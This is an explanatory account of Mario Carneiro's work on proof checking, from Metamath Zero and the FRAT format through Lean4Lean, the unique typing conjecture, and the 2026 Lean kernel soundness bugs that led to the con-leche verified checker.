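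Carneiro planned to write the MM0 checker in MMC. The compiler would then produce both the checker and a proof that the checker accepts only valid theorems, and the checker could verify that proof. Users would still have to trust the hardware, the operating system, the description of the processor and Peano arithmetic.

### What the dissertation finished

Carneiro defended *Metamath Zero: From Logic, to Proof Assistant, to Verified Compilation* in June 2022. According to Carneiro's announcement, the committee consisted of Avigad (chair), Hales, Harrison, and Wilfried Sieg of Carnegie Mellon.

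By then, Carneiro had built the arithmetic library and formal descriptions of both MM0 and the processor. He had also proved that no sequence of bytes stands for two different instructions. Comparing each of the about 46 instruction formats with every other would have meant 2,116 cases. Instead, he separated them in far fewer steps by testing one bit at a time, much as a processor does.

The dissertation states precisely what a self-verifying checker has to prove and provides many of the tools for proving it. The theorems about the compiler were still in progress, and the dissertation describes the final theorem, that the checker is correct, as "not yet complete". No finished proof appears to have been published since.

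Other projects had finished more of the proof. CakeML, a compiler for the programming language ML, has a proof of correctness that reaches machine code. Researchers carried out that proof in the proof assistant HOL4, but CakeML could not run HOL4, so it could not be used to run the check of its own proof. The proof also took about 14 hours to run. *Metamath Zero* projects that MM0's proof, which did not yet exist, would run at least a thousand times faster.

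People other than Carneiro have now written a checker for MM0. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes mm0-zig, which verifies .mmb files and can run in a web browser. The checker is part of a new version of Carnap, a system for teaching logic.

### SAT solvers and Mizar

Carneiro also worked on checking the output of other programs. When a SAT solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can record the facts it derived. The usual format, DRAT, does not include which earlier facts each new one depends on. Another program, the elaborator, has to work out these dependencies before a simple verified checker can run, and that can take longer than the original search.

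In "A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication" (2021), Seulkee Baek, Carneiro and Marijn Heule introduced FRAT, a format in which the solver can include these reasons wherever it has them, and the elaborator fills in only the rest. In their tests, this reduced the median elaboration time by more than 84%.

Mizar, a proof assistant that dates from the 1970s, has one of the largest libraries of formal mathematics, but it has no small kernel and does not produce detailed proofs that another program could check. Checking the library independently therefore required rewriting the checker. Carneiro did this in the programming language Rust and described the result in "Reimplementing Mizar in Rust" (2023). The new program checked the whole library several times faster than the original, and the work uncovered soundness bugs in the original.

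## What has Carneiro done since the doctorate, and what is the present role?

After defending the dissertation in June 2022, Carneiro stayed at Carnegie Mellon for postdoctoral work. The university's Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics supported Lean4Lean, his main project in these years. He still listed Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation on slides from July 24, 2024. By the end of March 2025, he had moved to the Formal Methods group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden.

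In July 2026, Carneiro was a postdoc in computing science at Chalmers, according to his staff page there. In his biography for a keynote that January, he described his current work as theorem prover design and proof translation, and he was still a maintainer of mathlib.

At Chalmers, Carneiro coauthored the colimits paper with Riehl and contributed to SynthLean. *A Certifying Proof Assistant for Synthetic Mathematics in Lean* (Nawrocki, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthLean as a tool that can be used to formalize different models of homotopy type theory, a logic whose types behave like geometric spaces.

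### Verified circuits in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life runs on an unlimited grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Hobbyists have used these rules to build working computers and patterns that simulate the Game of Life itself. In *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025), Magnus Myreen, who is also at Chalmers, and Carneiro built a pattern that simulates the game and proved that it works.

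Their circuits carry signals as streams of "lightweight spaceships", small patterns that travel across the grid. A spaceship stands for 1 and a gap for 0. When streams a and b collide in the right way, the spaceships that meet destroy each other, so one from a survives only where b has a gap, which gives "a and not b". Other patterns produce a steady stream of 1s, and using that stream as a gives "not b". Two collisions then give "a and b". Myreen and Carneiro started from gates of this kind that Nicholas Carlini had designed.

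They arranged the gates into a "mega-cell" of 3,150 by 3,150 cells that behaves like a single cell. A small loop stores whether that cell is alive. The mega-cell sends this value to its eight neighbours, receives theirs and adds them up. A train of spaceships moving slowly around the edge acts as a clock, timed to reach the loop when the new value is ready.

A gate constantly exchanges spaceships with its neighbours, which makes it hard to prove anything about one gate alone. Myreen and Carneiro therefore changed the rules at a gate's edges. Incoming spaceships appear at set times, and outgoing ones vanish once the proof has confirmed that they are there. When two gates are side by side, the spaceship that vanishes from one appears in the other, so the two changes cancel and the ordinary rules apply.

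To cover all possible inputs at once, they gave some cells formulas, such as "alive if this signal from a and that one from b are both 1", instead of fixed values. The proof assistant HOL4 then ran a gate for 60 steps and confirmed that the pattern came out the same except that every signal had moved one place along, which means the gate will keep working forever.

A program read a text diagram of the mega-cell and combined the theorems about its gates. This produced a formula for the cell's next value in terms of nine current values, and a check of all 512 combinations showed that the formula matches the rules of the game.

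The final theorem covers every starting pattern S and every number n. If the game starts from the mega-cells built for S and runs for 35,160 × n steps, one particular cell in each mega-cell shows the state of the corresponding cell of S after n steps. The formalization took about 9,500 lines and was, as far as Myreen and Carneiro knew, the first to verify constructions in a cellular automaton. They suggest using the same techniques on real hardware, where signals also take time to travel along wires.

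### A second checker for Lean 4

Lean 3 had several external checkers, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. The Lean 4 rewrite kept the kernel in C++ but added features to make it faster, and it introduced some soundness bugs. It also broke the existing external checkers by changing the interfaces they relied on.

In the 2026 paper on Lean4Lean, Carneiro called this "a cautionary tale". He argued that everyone makes mistakes, so developers need a process that catches them, through testing, independent reimplementation or formal verification. Testing does little against soundness bugs, which tend to occur in cases the developer never considered. Lean4Lean is a reimplementation of the kernel, and Carneiro is also trying to verify it.

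Lean4Lean reads the files that Lean produces when it compiles a library, sorts the definitions and theorems so that each comes after those it depends on, and checks them all. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the C++ kernel. It took 58.8 minutes to check mathlib and the libraries mathlib depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the C++ kernel. Carneiro puts the general slowdown at 20% to 50% and attributes it mainly to Lean's compiler. Lean4Lean leaves out one kernel feature, which runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, but mathlib doesn't use that feature.

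In an abstract for a 2025 conference, Carneiro described Lean4Lean as a "carbon copy" of the C++ kernel. It does the same things in the same order, so it is likely to repeat the kernel's mistakes, which makes it less useful as an independent check. But a proof that Lean4Lean is correct would also be strong evidence that the C++ code is correct.

### A bug found by a failed proof

The verification exposed a soundness bug while it was still far from complete. Lean stores a number with each expression that shows whether the expression contains variables it does not introduce. Carneiro tried to prove that this number was always right, but failed because Lean reserves only 20 bits for it and a deeply nested expression could need more.

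Lean checked for this overflow, but after printing an error message it continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". The kernel could then treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant. A variant of the bug made it possible to prove that the universes U₀ and U₁ were equal. U₀ would then be a member of itself, which Lean's infinite sequence of universes is meant to prevent.

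Lean's developers changed the code so that an overflow crashes the program. Carneiro considers this only a partial fix. In Lean's logic, one can still prove that the stored number never exceeds the 20-bit limit, but the true number can. The verification therefore has to assume that the two numbers are equal. This is false in principle, although Lean would crash before reaching a case where they differ.

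### What Carneiro has and has not proved

According to the 2025 abstract, Carneiro had barely started on proofs about the kernel's main functions. By the 2026 paper, he had verified the central ones, which infer an expression's type, simplify it, or test whether two expressions are equal. For example, he proved that if the equality test returns true, the two expressions are equal under Lean's rules.

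These proofs apply to a fixed collection of earlier definitions and theorems. Carneiro had not yet verified the function that adds new ones, which is an essential part of any kernel.

He had also done little on the theory of inductive types, which are Lean's standard way to define data. The natural numbers, for example, are defined by saying that zero is a number and every number has a successor. Lean4Lean can check such definitions, but Carneiro had not yet worked out formally what a valid one should add to the theory.

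MetaRocq is a similar project for the proof assistant Rocq. Its researchers have proved more about their checker than Carneiro has about his, but theirs cannot yet check Rocq's standard library. Carneiro chose to match the real kernel's features first and prove the program correct later.

### The unique typing theorem

The verification also depends on unique typing, the claim that if a term has two types, Lean's rules make them equal. For example, a list with four entries can have the types "list of length 4" and "list of length 2 + 2", but these are the same type once Lean does the addition. Some of the kernel's shortcuts are safe only if unique typing holds.

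On March 15, 2018, Carneiro announced a proof in *unique typing*, a discussion on Lean's chat forum. When Simon Hudon asked whether it was a Lean proof, Carneiro replied that it was still informal, but subtle enough that formalizing it might be a good idea. The proof went into the 2019 master's thesis.

In the Lean4Lean paper, which first appeared in 2024, Carneiro changed unique typing from a theorem to a conjecture because a technical step in the proof was wrong.

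This is difficult because typing and equality depend on each other. Typing depends on equality because a term's type can change to an equal one, and equality depends on typing because Lean treats two proofs of the same statement as equal. To avoid circular reasoning, Carneiro sorted typing facts into numbered levels.

The mistake concerned substitution. Suppose that:

- e has type α at level i, given a variable x of type β
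- e′ has type β at level j

Replacing x with e′ in e should give a term of type α. The proof needs this fact at level max(i, j), but it holds only at level i + j. For instance, if i and j are both 3, level 3 is needed, but the fact holds only at level 6. Carneiro concluded that this way of assigning levels cannot work with substitution.

The consistency theorem still holds because the thesis also describes ways to build the set model without unique typing. But Carneiro needs some form of unique typing to prove the checker correct.

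The 2026 paper still lists unique typing as a conjecture. Carneiro believes it is true and points to possible approaches from work on MetaRocq. Another option is to write every term with its type attached, which would make unique typing almost automatic. But someone would then have to prove that the kernel's ordinary terms can be converted to this form, which is much the same problem.

In 2018, Carneiro also expected to prove consistency and then prove that simplifying a Lean expression always ends. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand later constructed an example where it does not. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls to its central functions, a limit high enough for it to check all of mathlib.

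### The kernel bugs of 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the disproof exploited a missing check on nested inductive types, which refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

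The kernel's rules were sound, but its code did not follow them. Lean4Lean could not serve as a second check here because it had the same bug. Carneiro had ported its code for inductive types from the kernel and had not yet verified that code. De Moura wrote that completing this part of the proof would have revealed the bug.

Nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, had the missing check. But a version from a week earlier also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. Daniel Selsam, by then at OpenAI, used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which Nanoda caught.

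### Con-leche

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that waiting for Carneiro to finish Lean4Lean had seemed the best plan. The new bugs made the matter urgent, so Breitner looked for another way.

On July 30, Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. The checker handled a sizeable part of mathlib but was too slow. One reason was that knowing which set a function's output belongs to does not show that the function received a suitable input. Lean's typing rules would normally settle this, but Breitner had no finished theory of those rules, so the checker had to do extra work.

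He later turned to con-leche, a checker with one proof that covers everything it accepts. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which follows the model in Carneiro's thesis. In October, de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude had written both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

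The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so some of the circularity that Carneiro discussed in the dissertation remains. Con-leche can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight processor threads.

Lean 4.35.0 includes con-leche, Lean4Lean, nanoda and con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that protects against bugs in Lean's compiler. A single command rechecks a project with all four. Carneiro said in the 2025 abstract that he would like Lean4Lean to replace the C++ kernel, but the decision was up to the Lean FRO. For now, Lean4Lean is an additional check.

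In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Breitner, people who rushed to check the proof used a checker called con-leche. Carneiro's set model is the basis of con-leche's own correctness proof, though he did not write the checker.

### The state of Lean4Lean's own proof

In October, de Moura expected the verification of Lean4Lean to be complete within a few months. He considered the verification important even with con-leche available, because Lean4Lean closely follows the official kernel. Carneiro's latest packaged version of Lean4Lean dates from October 10, 2026.

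On December 3, Breitner mentioned rumours that the metatheory, the formal account of Lean's rules and their properties, was finished. He added that only AI had done it, so it was not yet published. Carneiro does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. In his 2026 paper, unique typing is still a conjecture, and the theory of inductive types is the largest theoretical task left.
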